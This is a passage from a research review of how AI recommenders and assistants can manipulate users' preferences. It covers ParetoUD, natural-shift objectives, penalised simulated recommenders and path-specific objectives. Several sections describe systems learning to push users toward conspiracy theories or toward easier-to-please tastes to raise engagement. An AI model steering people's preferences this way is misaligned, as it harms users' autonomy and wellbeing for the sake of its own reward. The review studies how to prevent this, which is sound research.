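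The policies for Bob assume that he starts out uninterested and that the interaction lasts at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues regard both showing Bob conspiracies and pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both without requiring the designer to choose which version of each man to trust, and they do so by having the system do nothing.

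The problem with real-time reward, which resembles how many recommenders are trained, extends beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for finite settings without chance, in which a person can change from one version of themselves to a second but cannot change back. If the second version can have a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

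Real-time reward can favour a change that both the original and the changed person oppose. In one example, the original person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person values them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the system keeps influencing the person until the last step because the changed person scores both options higher. A designer who finds this unacceptable has a reason to look for a stricter rule.

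### Why inaction is the only policy left for Bob

When Bob is uninterested in conspiracy theories, he values the assistant doing nothing at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he believes in them, he values the assistant doing nothing at −100 and being shown another at 100. Showing him one makes him a believer at the next step, while doing nothing makes him uninterested again.

Over H steps, showing conspiracies every time earns a real-time reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), and always doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so doing nothing earns more. With three they are 100 and 30, so the system shows Bob conspiracies and he comes to believe them.

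Carroll and colleagues argue that the calculation only makes sense if 100 points mean the same to Bob after he becomes a believer as they did before. Without that assumption, the numbers can't be used to defend the result by showing that Bob is better off. The original Bob couldn't protect himself by reporting a stronger dislike, because the believer could report a stronger liking in return, and there would be no obvious place to stop.

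Constrained real-time reward keeps the same total but restricts which policies the system may use:

maximise the expected sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction).

The hope is that a system with no way to gain by changing people's preferences could satisfy their current ones as well as possible. Doing nothing keeps Bob uninterested throughout, so every permitted policy must also keep him uninterested. Showing a conspiracy at any step before the last would break the constraint. Showing one at the last step would be too late to affect the sequence, but the reward would be −100 instead of 10. Doing nothing is therefore the only optimal policy. The constraint works like a penalty with an unlimited λ, since no amount of reward can make up for even a slight shift.

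ParetoUD takes a different approach and allows influence that every version of the person accepts. It has two requirements. The policy must be unambiguously desirable, which means that for every θ,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ judges every step. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that meet the first requirement. No other such policy may be at least as good for every version of the person and better for one of them.

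Suppose a policy shows Bob an average of k conspiracies over H steps. The uninterested Bob values this policy at 10H − 110k and inaction at 10H, so he considers any k above zero worse than inaction. The believer values the policy at −100H + 200k, so he wants k to be as large as possible. Both can accept a policy only if k is zero, which leaves only inaction. Inaction is the worst available policy by the believer's standards, but it still passes because ParetoUD compares every policy with inaction.

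The size of the disagreement makes no difference. If conspiracies lowered the uninterested Bob's score by one point and raised the believer's by a million, the answer would still be inaction. The advantage is that the designer never has to compare one version's points with another's. But a single objection is enough to block a policy, just as a single extreme model can determine a worst-case penalty.

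Every version that the person could become under some policy has this veto, however unlikely that version is and however it might come about. Carroll and colleagues note that including further versions, even ones the person could never become, makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy. The more an assistant is able to change people, the more versions of them it has to satisfy, even if it never uses that ability.

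### The same numbers with a better outcome

Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she wouldn't welcome it. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so under both cautious objectives she stays on the couch.

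No rule that uses only these numbers can both protect Bob from conspiracy theories and get Diana to exercise. Doing both also requires information about which change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that nudging Diana is clearly right, since it may be paternalistic, and they rate inaction as roughly acceptable. Inaction would be less acceptable if she had signed up for a trainer because she knew she would resist exercising.

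*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a similar ambiguity in real people's moral choices. Some participants took fewer features of the scenarios into account in later sessions, and their behaviour alone did not show why. They may have stopped considering all the information, which would be a reason to ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices would be the better guide.

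ParetoUD sometimes recommends action. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to recommend either career and rules out inaction. Persuading Taylor would still violate the constrained objective if the period considered is long enough to include Taylor's later preferences.

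For the schoolteacher considering nursing, a firm recommendation to resign might fail under ParetoUD because the version of the teacher who stays in the job would object. Suggesting a few days on a hospital ward might pass, since it has little downside and could be useful whichever career the teacher ends up in. ParetoUD is stricter about large, divisive changes than about advice that helps people decide.

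But agreement among all versions of a person does not guarantee a good result. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two, as he originally wanted. ParetoUD selects this policy. Yet measured by the preferences he holds at the time, his reward falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Each version of him judges his water intake by its own fixed standard, and none accounts for how unpleasant it is to become anxious.

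### What natural shifts leave out

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid the rigidity of judging everything by a person's initial preferences. At each step it uses the preferences the person would probably have had if the system had done nothing:

maximise the expected sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

Someone whose tastes would have changed anyway is therefore not held to the old ones. The 2022 recommender experiment used a similar idea, as do path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive to change preferences. Unlike the constrained objective, natural shifts reward allows influence, but the system gets no extra reward if the changed person is easier to please.

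Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this means giving up on helping people change in better ways than they would have by themselves. Without the trainer, Diana would stay tired, so the objective scores every nudge at −100, using her tired preferences, no matter how much she would value exercise afterwards. Similarly, a therapy chatbot would have reason to help Charlie question his unhealthy thought patterns only if he would have questioned them anyway, although he may need the help more if he would not.

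The loss is smaller when people already want the result, as when a smoker wishes to quit. Natural shifts reward leaves out the value of help that people would appreciate only after they had changed. Some education is like this, because a student may not know why a subject is worth studying until they have learned some of it.

Using natural shifts doesn't prevent harmful influence either. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would keep dreaming of being a poet, and judged by that preference, he should become one. The objective therefore favours encouraging him, although he would be unhappy as a poet and would value that life at −10 per step.

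### Should a system that can only do nothing exist?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if ParetoUD rules out every action, developers may want to reconsider building the system at all. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If a company can make its recommender useful only by changing people in ways that some version of them would reject, perhaps it should not look for a more permissive objective.

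This argument is strong in Bob's case, where the system can offer only conspiracy theories. It is weaker for a general assistant, because most of what the assistant does may be unobjectionable and its designers could restrict or remove the functions that fail. Disagreement between versions of a person also doesn't show that the help is bad. Diana's tired and energised selves will disagree about any trainer who insists on exercise, yet people still hire human trainers who do.

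The argument also depends on what would happen without the system. In the formal examples, a person's preferences develop naturally if the system does nothing, but a real user may turn to a friend, an advertisement or a different chatbot. Kanwal and Tran propose choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational system. They add that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's current path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. If the baseline for an AI tutor is a good human tutor, an AI tutor that taught nothing would depart from that baseline and so would count as influencing the student.

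In one of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies, doing nothing is harmless because of the default they chose. A recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait, which gets more immediate engagement but makes users lose trust. Under both cautious objectives, the optimal policy is to show news. But Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, reasoning that a feed based on users' votes would probably show it by default, so the "inactive" recommender is still useful to its readers.

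### What such small examples can prove

Bob's and Diana's cases are counterexamples, so they show only that such failures can happen. Constrained real-time reward selects inaction in all five of the listed examples and ParetoUD in four, but Carroll and colleagues designed the examples to expose weaknesses in the objectives, so these counts are not estimates of how often a deployed system would be passive. Bob's world has one external state, two versions of Bob and two actions, which leaves no room for a compromise such as showing him a documentary about why people believe in conspiracies. A real assistant has a huge range of possible replies, and some of them may satisfy every version of a user.

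However, a real user can change in many more ways than Bob can, and each may bring another objection. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly what every version of the person wants and how one turns into another. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion because the disagreement remains even with perfect knowledge. In practice, the designer would have to estimate all of this, and assuming the worst about what is uncertain would add the problem of model C to the problem of Bob.

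Changing Bob's rewards could easily alter how many steps it takes before real-time reward favours conspiracies, but ParetoUD depends only on whether each version of the person prefers the policy to inaction. Estimating how often ParetoUD would lead to passivity would therefore require measuring how often, for ordinary requests, people before and after a change disagree about whether the help was worth having. Carroll and colleagues leave such studies with real human data to future work.

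### Later responses

Kanwal and Tran responded to these results in 2026, calling ParetoUD highly conservative and arguing that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers also decide how to evaluate changes in preferences. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it fails the efficiency requirement if another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Their broader criticism still applies when the versions disagree about every available action.

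One proposal replaces a ban on influence with a budget. The designer chooses a baseline policy and measures, at each step, how far a user's expected preferences diverge from those expected under the baseline. The total divergence must not exceed B, and the divergence at any single step must not exceed δ. Within those limits, the system can pursue the user's well-being without a penalty for each small change.

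In the teacher example, with A at 90% and B at 10%, a limit of 1.5 would allow the recommendation, whose average shift is 1.4. The recommendation would keep its full value of 6 and easily beat the list. But a small increase in its predicted shift could rule it out, whereas a penalty would lower its score gradually. The choice of models still matters. If the designer applied the same limit to the worst case, model B would rule out the recommendation and model C would also rule out the list, leaving only silence.

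Measuring expected preferences can miss large shifts that a worst-case measure would catch. If a reply is equally likely to push the teacher strongly towards nursing or strongly away from it, the two shifts cancel out in the average and the reply uses none of the budget. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and they have not tested the proposal on users or in simulation.

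Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with a requirement that people not regret the outcome when they judge it by their final preferences. This requirement alone would allow Bob's conversion, since he is happy with it once he believes. A low enough budget could prevent the conversion, but it would also stop Diana's trainer, because the two cases involve the same shift. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This could separate the two cases, since it would exclude most conspiracy theories but still allow the nudge to exercise.

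*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from a single user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the connections between people and the differences among them. If ParetoUD were extended to a whole population and every possible version of every person had a veto, it would be harder to satisfy than the original. One version of one person could then block an assistant whose advice affected many people.

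## The main simulated recommender experiment and what its penalty cost

Bob's and Diana's cases show that a rule against influence can leave a system with nothing useful to do. Measuring how much less useful a milder penalty would make a system that still has plenty to offer requires training the same system with and without the penalty and comparing the results. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2022 with a recommender and simulated users.

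The experiment required simulated users because a fixed set of records cannot show how people would respond to a recommender they never used. The penalty also depends on users' true preferences, which the researchers could look up only in a simulation.

### The simulated users

Each user's preference and each item of content is a point on a circle, measured in degrees. Carroll and colleagues' conference slides labelled two kinds of preference "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism". The value a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between their two points. An item exactly to the user's taste is worth 1, one 90° away is worth 0, and one on the opposite side of the circle is worth −1. The study calls this value engagement. It isn't a count of clicks, because every user picks one item at every step.

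A feed is a mixture of content types. The chance that a user picks a particular type is proportional to

(share of the feed) × e^(β × engagement),

where β sets how reliably the user follows their own taste. If two types are equally common in the feed, a user with β = 1 is about 7 times as likely to pick one that suits them perfectly as one from the opposite side of the circle. With β = 4, the user is about 3,000 times as likely to do so.

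β depends on the user's position on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a feed contained every type of content in equal amounts, a user at 80° would get an average engagement of about 0.45 per step and a user at 270° about 0.86. Moving someone from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles their engagement because they choose more predictably, though the feed is no better. Carroll and colleagues built in this difference to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users.

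Users' preferences also change in response to what they see, following an economic model by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each feed, the user expects future feeds to be a more extreme version of it. For example, someone whose feed was 60% sensational news, 30% dry journalism and 10% sport would expect about 89% sensational news from then on. The user then tends to move towards preferences that would make the expected content more enjoyable, but slowly, because their current preferences still have 90% of the weight in this choice.

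All the users began near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. When a recommender showed them random content, they tended to drift towards the nearby peak at 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them the other way, to the peak at 270°, 140° from where they started. A myopic recommender, trained to maximise only the next interaction, pushed them in the same direction as the long-term one, but less strongly.

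### The safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues penalised departures from two safe preference shifts rather than defining harmful ones. One safe shift was to keep the user's initial preferences, and the other was the natural preference shift. They reasoned that a system that stays close to changes its designers trust is unlikely to do much damage.

Their ideal of a natural shift is one that would happen to a person who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such person exists to collect data from, so they used a recommender that shows random content as an approximation. A random feed still affects its readers, but it has no goal that their changing preferences could serve.

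The penalty doesn't measure the angle between two sets of preferences. Instead, it compares how different versions of the user would value the items the user picked. Let E be the value of those items by the preferences the user has at the time, I their value by the user's initial preferences, and N their value by the preferences the user would have had with random content. The distances from the two safe shifts are E − I and E − N. If both have the same penalty weight λ, the objective is

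E − λ(E − I) − λ(E − N) = (1 − 2λ)E + λI + λN.

Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1/3. At λ = 1/2, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective. Above that, the recommender would gain by showing people things they currently dislike. A heavy penalty of this kind therefore makes the system serve preferences the user may no longer have, whereas a heavy penalty in the grid worlds made silence the best option.

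The table below applies the objective to single items, for a user who started at 130° and would have drifted to 80° if shown random content. These are worked examples, not results from the study.

| User's taste now | Item | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130° | 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 270° | 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
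| 270° | 120° | −0.87 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A recommender with this objective gains little by moving anyone to 270°, because the content that suits people there scores badly on both their initial and natural preferences. But if someone reaches 270° for their own reasons, an item they dislike still scores higher than one they like, because their initial and natural preferences together outweigh their current ones.

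### What the penalty did

Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders, one for each combination of penalty or no penalty and short or long horizon. In the main comparison, the recommenders learned by interacting directly with the simulated users, and the penalty used the users' true preference dynamics. Each score is a total over a series of interactions, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Value of the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
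|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its content was worthless on average when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty raised the value by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and the value by natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. It also kept users' preferences much closer to where they had started.

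The penalised long-horizon recommender suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, by 6.21 to 5.28, and its distance from the initial preferences was negative by the study's measure. The users' tastes had evidently shifted somewhat, but the items they picked still fitted their old tastes better. This mismatch may explain part of the lost engagement, and it is the problem with treating initial preferences as the standard. A recommender penalised only for departing from natural shifts might have lost less engagement, but Carroll and colleagues did not report one.

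### How large the cost was

The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised and unpenalised versions were otherwise trained the same way, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalised version's engagement was also about 8% lower than that of the unpenalised myopic recommender, which scored 5.71. These two systems also differ in horizon, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone. It is more relevant to a company considering replacing its myopic recommender with a penalised long-horizon one.

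If each run lasted ten steps, as in the study's training data, engagement averaged 0.75 per step without the penalty and 0.53 with it. A user would get the same engagement from items about 42° and 58° away from their taste, respectively. The unpenalised myopic recommender's average corresponds to about 55°.

Carroll and colleagues say the penalised system achieved its results at a "slight expense" in engagement. The 8% figure fits that description, but the sentence is about adding the penalty to the long-horizon system, for which the figure is 30%, and that is not slight. They may have meant that the loss was slight compared with the gain, since engagement fell by 2.21 while the value by initial preferences rose by 6.29 and the value by natural preferences by 5.66. The abstract of the published paper makes the more modest claim that such recommenders can avoid manipulation "while still generating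 engagement", which the results support.

The penalised myopic recommender had an engagement of 6.20, about 9% higher than the unpenalised myopic system, and also did better by both other standards. This complicates the idea that a penalty always makes a recommender perform worse. A myopic recommender doesn't plan ahead, so it can miss opportunities for engagement that a penalty happens to lead it towards. Carroll and colleagues call the penalised system's behaviour somewhat arbitrary and don't explain the gain. They report standard errors below 0.1, so chance differences between the simulated runs cannot account for it. However, those errors reflect variation between runs of a trained recommender and may not show how much the results would change if someone retrained it.

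*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier summary of the project, argues for penalties as an alternative to myopic (short-horizon) training, which it describes as "artificially stifling the capabilities of the system". But in the full experiment, the penalised long-horizon recommender produced less engagement than either myopic one. Its longer horizon instead helped it keep users close to the safe shifts.

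It is also unclear how much of the 30% was a loss to the users. Some of the unpenalised system's engagement of 7.49 came from moving users' preferences to 270°, where they are easier to please, and the penalty is meant to give up that engagement. Judged by their initial preferences, users were far better off with the penalised system. They lose from the penalty only when judged by their preferences at the time, which the unpenalised recommender partly created. But those are also the preferences of the people actually using the service, so a designer needs a reason to ignore them.

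Carroll and colleagues prefer to judge the systems by the sum of the three values, which they see as a hedge between imperfect definitions of what is good for a user. On this measure, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 35% worse than the unpenalised myopic one, which was 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. But the penalised long-horizon system was trained to maximise this sum, so its high score shows that the training worked and the objective was achievable, not that users were better off. Engagement has the opposite bias, because the unpenalised systems were trained to maximise it. The study has no measure of welfare that is independent of both.

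### How the learned model understated the cost

A real company would not know its users' preference dynamics and could not safely train a manipulative recommender on them. So Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a designer could instead use a model of these dynamics learned from records. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained a small neural network on three-quarters of them to predict a user's preferences at the next step from their past feeds and choices.

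The records contain choices but no preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used the choice formula to convert each predicted preference into a predicted choice, then adjusted the network until its predicted choices matched the recorded ones. The designer must therefore already know how people choose between items, given their preferences. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice formula, it still predicted preferences about as well as a method with full knowledge of the dynamics. Larger errors in the formula made the predictions worse. The researchers report testing inaccurate formulas only for predicting preferences, not for the cost of the penalty.

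The learned model could stand in for the users while a recommender was being trained, and it could estimate how a finished recommender would perform. The table below compares its estimates with the true engagement for the long-horizon systems.

| Where the recommender was trained | How engagement was measured | No penalty | Penalised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the true users | True value | 7.49 | 5.28 | 30% |
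| With the true users | Learned model's estimate | 5.58 | 5.42 | 3% |
| In the learned model | True value | 6.40 | 5.48 | 14% |
| In the learned model | Learned model's estimate | 6.49 | 5.78 | 11% |

For the recommenders trained with the true users, the learned model estimated a fall of 0.16, when the true fall was 2.21. Given the standard errors, a designer who relied on the estimate could reasonably have concluded that the penalty caused no loss.

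Almost all of the error came from the unpenalised system. The model underestimated that system's engagement by 1.91 and also underestimated how far the system had shifted users' preferences. It put the value by initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08, and the value by natural preferences at 2.05 instead of −1.09. Both underestimates would follow if the model failed to predict that users would reach 270°, where they would be easy to please.

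The training data may explain this. Half of the histories came from a recommender that picked a feed at random from a large set, and half came from one that showed the full range of content 80% of the time. Few of those users would have seen feeds that pushed them in the same direction for ten steps in a row, as the long-horizon recommender could do. A real platform's records might have the opposite gap, with plenty of steering and very little random content, which would make natural shifts harder to estimate.

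The estimate was much closer for the recommenders trained inside the learned model. The true fall was from 6.40 to 5.48, or 14%, and the estimated fall was 11%. The true fall was smaller than 30% mainly because the unpenalised system was worse at raising engagement. Its flawed model of the users led it to move them even further from their initial preferences than the system trained with the true users did, while getting less engagement. The loss from a penalty therefore depends on how effective the recommender would have been without it. A better model of people would make the unpenalised system more engaging, so the loss could look larger.

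Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates kept the systems in the same order, which is true of the sum of the three values when each penalised system is compared with its unpenalised counterpart. That is enough to tell a designer which of the two is closer to the safe shifts. But the order changed for engagement across all four systems, where the system with the highest true engagement came third in the estimates. A learned model of this quality could help a company spot a manipulative recommender, but it would be a poor guide to what users or the company would give up by penalising that recommender.

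### What the design leaves out

Simulated users had to pick an item at every step, so the recommender always had to recommend something and users could never close the app. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding the option of choosing nothing. The experiment therefore can't show whether a penalty would make a recommender passive, which was the main concern in the grid worlds and the formal examples.

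If a step without a choice counted as zero on all three terms, staying silent throughout would have scored zero, far below the 16.05 that the penalised long-horizon recommender scored in total. Recommending scored well because plenty of content suited the users' old and current tastes at once. For the person who has already moved to 270°, showing what they now like scores −0.75, which is worse than silence. Showing them an item at 120° scores 0.88, but only if they choose it, and someone free to ignore the feed probably wouldn't. The recommender would be most likely to stay silent for people whose tastes had changed the most.

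The recommender also had only six kinds of feed, each centred on a different part of the circle, and none was the evenly mixed feed used to define natural shifts. A system that could show that feed might have kept preferences closer to their natural course, though the effect on engagement is hard to predict.

The study reports results for only one set of weights, whereas SafeLife was tested with a range of them. Readers therefore can't tell whether half the penalty would have given most of the protection with a small part of the loss in engagement, or whether a slightly larger penalty would have made engagement collapse. Testing more weights would have taken little computing power, since each recommender trained in less than half an hour on a laptop.

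The simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient, and none of the users wanted to change or had an opinion about the direction of the drift. The experiment could therefore measure what users gained from protection against unwanted change, but not what they might lose by missing a change they would have welcomed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the method's reasoning promising but its execution "lacking", because it uses random content to define natural preference shifts and ignores which preferences people want to have.

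People can have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A person may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike a food and wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on good food. A recommender that gradually introduced this author to mushroom recipes would be doing something useful, yet the 2022 penalty would count the new taste against it unless random recipes would have produced the same result. Ashton and Franklin argue that denying people a change they want is also bad, because it can trap them in preferences they would rather not have.

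Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item might change their preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would reduce the loss caused by the penalty, because a change the user had agreed to would no longer count as a departure from the safe shifts. But they admit that a recommender might then influence users' meta-preferences instead, so that users consented to changes they would once have refused.

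Carroll and colleagues accepted that the penalty would apply to some harmless changes. The recommender could not distinguish a reader who moved from 130° to 200° after a few excellent articles from one it had worn down with clickbait. The penalty would also count against changes that were better than the way a user's preferences would naturally have developed, a weakness they acknowledged in 2024. The simulation cannot show how common or valuable such improvements are.

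The 30% loss of simulated engagement depends on the shape of the circle, the height of the two peaks and where the users start, so it doesn't translate into a 30% loss for real users. The loss would probably be smaller if people were equally predictable everywhere, because a recommender would then have less to gain from moving them. Measuring what recommendations are worth to real people would require field experiments.

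### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or repeated it with a range of penalty weights. Later papers have mostly cited it as one approach among several. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), for example, distinguishes between learning preference dynamics from data, as Carroll and colleagues did, and taking them from existing theories. It takes the second approach, using a model in which people interpret new information in line with what they already believe.

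The nearest independent evidence measures how much recommenders manipulate preferences, but not what users lose when this is prevented. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) tested several standard recommendation algorithms in four simulated environments, two with hand-written rules for user behaviour and two with behaviour learned from data. Before receiving any recommendations, each simulated user rated every document separately to record their initial preferences. The algorithms that performed better on conventional measures such as clicks also manipulated preferences more. Users clicked more often, but a smaller share of their clicks went to documents they had originally favoured.

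One method raised clicks by placing a document next to similar but worse ones, which made it look more attractive. Those extra clicks have little to do with understanding what people like, so users would lose little without them. Zhu and colleagues also found that algorithms tended to be more manipulative when their training data came from a more manipulative system. They recommend that researchers treat recommendation as a problem with a limit on manipulation, but their benchmark measures manipulation, not what would be lost by limiting it.

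The penalty could reduce engagement by a considerably different amount if preferences changed according to a different rule. In the 2022 experiment, a user's preference has a direction but a fixed strength, so nobody becomes more enthusiastic or gets bored. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates users whose preferences can also grow or fade. With mere exposure, in which people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, engagement rose as the effect became stronger, so the paper questions whether engagement is a valid measure for people whose preferences change. With operant conditioning, in which a pleasant surprise strengthens a taste, preferences alternately grew and weakened, and engagement fell when they weakened. A penalised recommender that keeps showing familiar content might therefore lose less than 30% of its engagement if familiarity makes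 people like things more, and much more than that if they need surprises to stay interested.

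## Other simulations: removing the incentive, limiting exposure, and helping users form preferences

The 2022 recommender experiment measured the loss from penalising a recommender for influencing users' tastes, and its users began with tastes that could be pushed in a convenient direction. Some other simulations removed the reward for influence without adding a penalty, and others let users protect themselves by clicking less. In two simulations from 2026, users began without some of the preferences they needed, and the agent had to help form them.

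### Leaving influence unrewarded

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed removing a recommender's incentive to change its users, rather than penalizing it for changing them. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and a system with an incentive to change it could easily do harm. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

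For a recommender, it works in four steps:

1. The designer separates users' preferences, which are delicate, from things the recommender may try to change, such as how often people use the service.
2. The designer chooses a baseline, such as random recommendations, and predicts how preferences would develop under it.
3. The training procedure calculates the reward for each possible recommendation as if users had the baseline preferences, whatever the recommendation would really do to them.
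4. The recommender learns to choose the recommendations with the highest calculated reward.

Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z_a), where a is the action and Z_a the preferences that result from it. The path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the baseline action. If a recommendation makes users easier to please, that effect neither raises nor lowers its score, and the objective has no penalty weight that could be set too high.

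Simulating a trusted baseline policy is the most principled way to predict the baseline preferences. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how preferences usually develop or assume they stay the same. The method resembles the natural shifts reward that Carroll and colleagues analysed in 2024.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, which makes the short path worthless. It therefore takes the long path and earns 1, losing only the extra reward it could have gained by pushing the person into the river.

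If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Similarly, a recommender could adapt to a user's new interest in gardening but gain nothing from causing that interest.

The path-specific objective has a mixed effect on advice. Suppose that recommending a trial period on a hospital ward is worth 5 points, 4 from changing the schoolteacher's mind and 1 from practical information about arranging it. If the designer treats preferences, but not factual beliefs, as delicate, the objective counts only the 1 point for practical information. A neutral list worth 2 points for its facts would score higher, and silence would score 0. The assistant therefore no longer has an incentive to stay silent, as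 it did under a heavy penalty, but it would still choose the list over the recommendation, which is the better answer.

### The test with a simulated news feed

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender shows an article to a user, who clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. Users also become more interested in whatever type of article they see, whether or not they click.

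Krueger and colleagues simulated twenty recommenders, each learning to predict what its users will like. Every ten steps, a procedure called population-based training replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. They found that this selection can increase preference shifts even when the performance measure stays the same, because a recommender whose users have become more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to be copied.

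Farquhar and colleagues changed how they scored recommenders when choosing which to copy, using users' baseline preferences instead of their actual ones. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the baseline reduced the shift in users' preferences, and simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, because the researchers had not treated it as delicate. Training took less than 15% longer.

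They report that the recommenders achieved this "without meaningful harm to accuracy", but they show accuracy only in a graph, without a percentage. The result is encouraging but hard to compare with the 30% loss of engagement in the 2022 experiment. The loss here may have been smaller because the recommenders had less to gain from influencing users. Preferences changed slowly in this simulation, whereas the 2022 simulation included a position on the circle where users were nearly twice as rewarding to serve.

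The method did not stop preferences from shifting. Even random recommendations caused some change, because users became more interested in everything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because users kept seeing the same topics. Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they can't benefit from changes they caused. It worked in their simpler tests but not in the news feed. Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the shift, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and the shift larger.

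### When unintended influence does harm

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the influence it has by accident is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

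They also raise the serious objection that the content a user finds most interesting may be the content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone's politics would still show it, because the user's existing preferences are enough to make them click, and the path-specific objective would reward those clicks in full. No one has a general way to prove stability either, though one harmful example can disprove it.

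The method lets a recommender keep doing whatever pleases users as they are, so they lose little. But its protection is limited, because in the news feed, what pleased users also changed their preferences.

Using the method outside a simulation raises a further problem. Even a perfect experiment on users can't separate multi-step effects that pass through their preferences from those that don't, so designers would need additional assumptions about how people change.

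### Users who protect themselves

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, put no restriction on the recommender and asked what users could achieve by clicking less. In their model, an opinion x is a number from −1 to 1, such as from strongly against a bill to strongly in favour of it. If a user with initial opinion x₀ clicks on content with position u, their next opinion is

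αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u,

where α and β set how much weight the initial and current opinions have. If the user doesn't click, the content has no effect and their opinion moves back towards x₀.

Users benefit from the content they click on but dislike ending up far from where they started. Their utility is

w × (average benefit from content) − (1 − w) × |final opinion − x₀|,

where w is the weight they give to content. The average includes steps without a click, which bring no benefit. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh divide time into blocks and compare three policies. Under the fixed policy, the user clicks on everything. Under the decreasing policy, the user clicks less in each block until they stop altogether. Under the adaptive policy, the user cuts back only if a block ends with their opinion too far from x₀.

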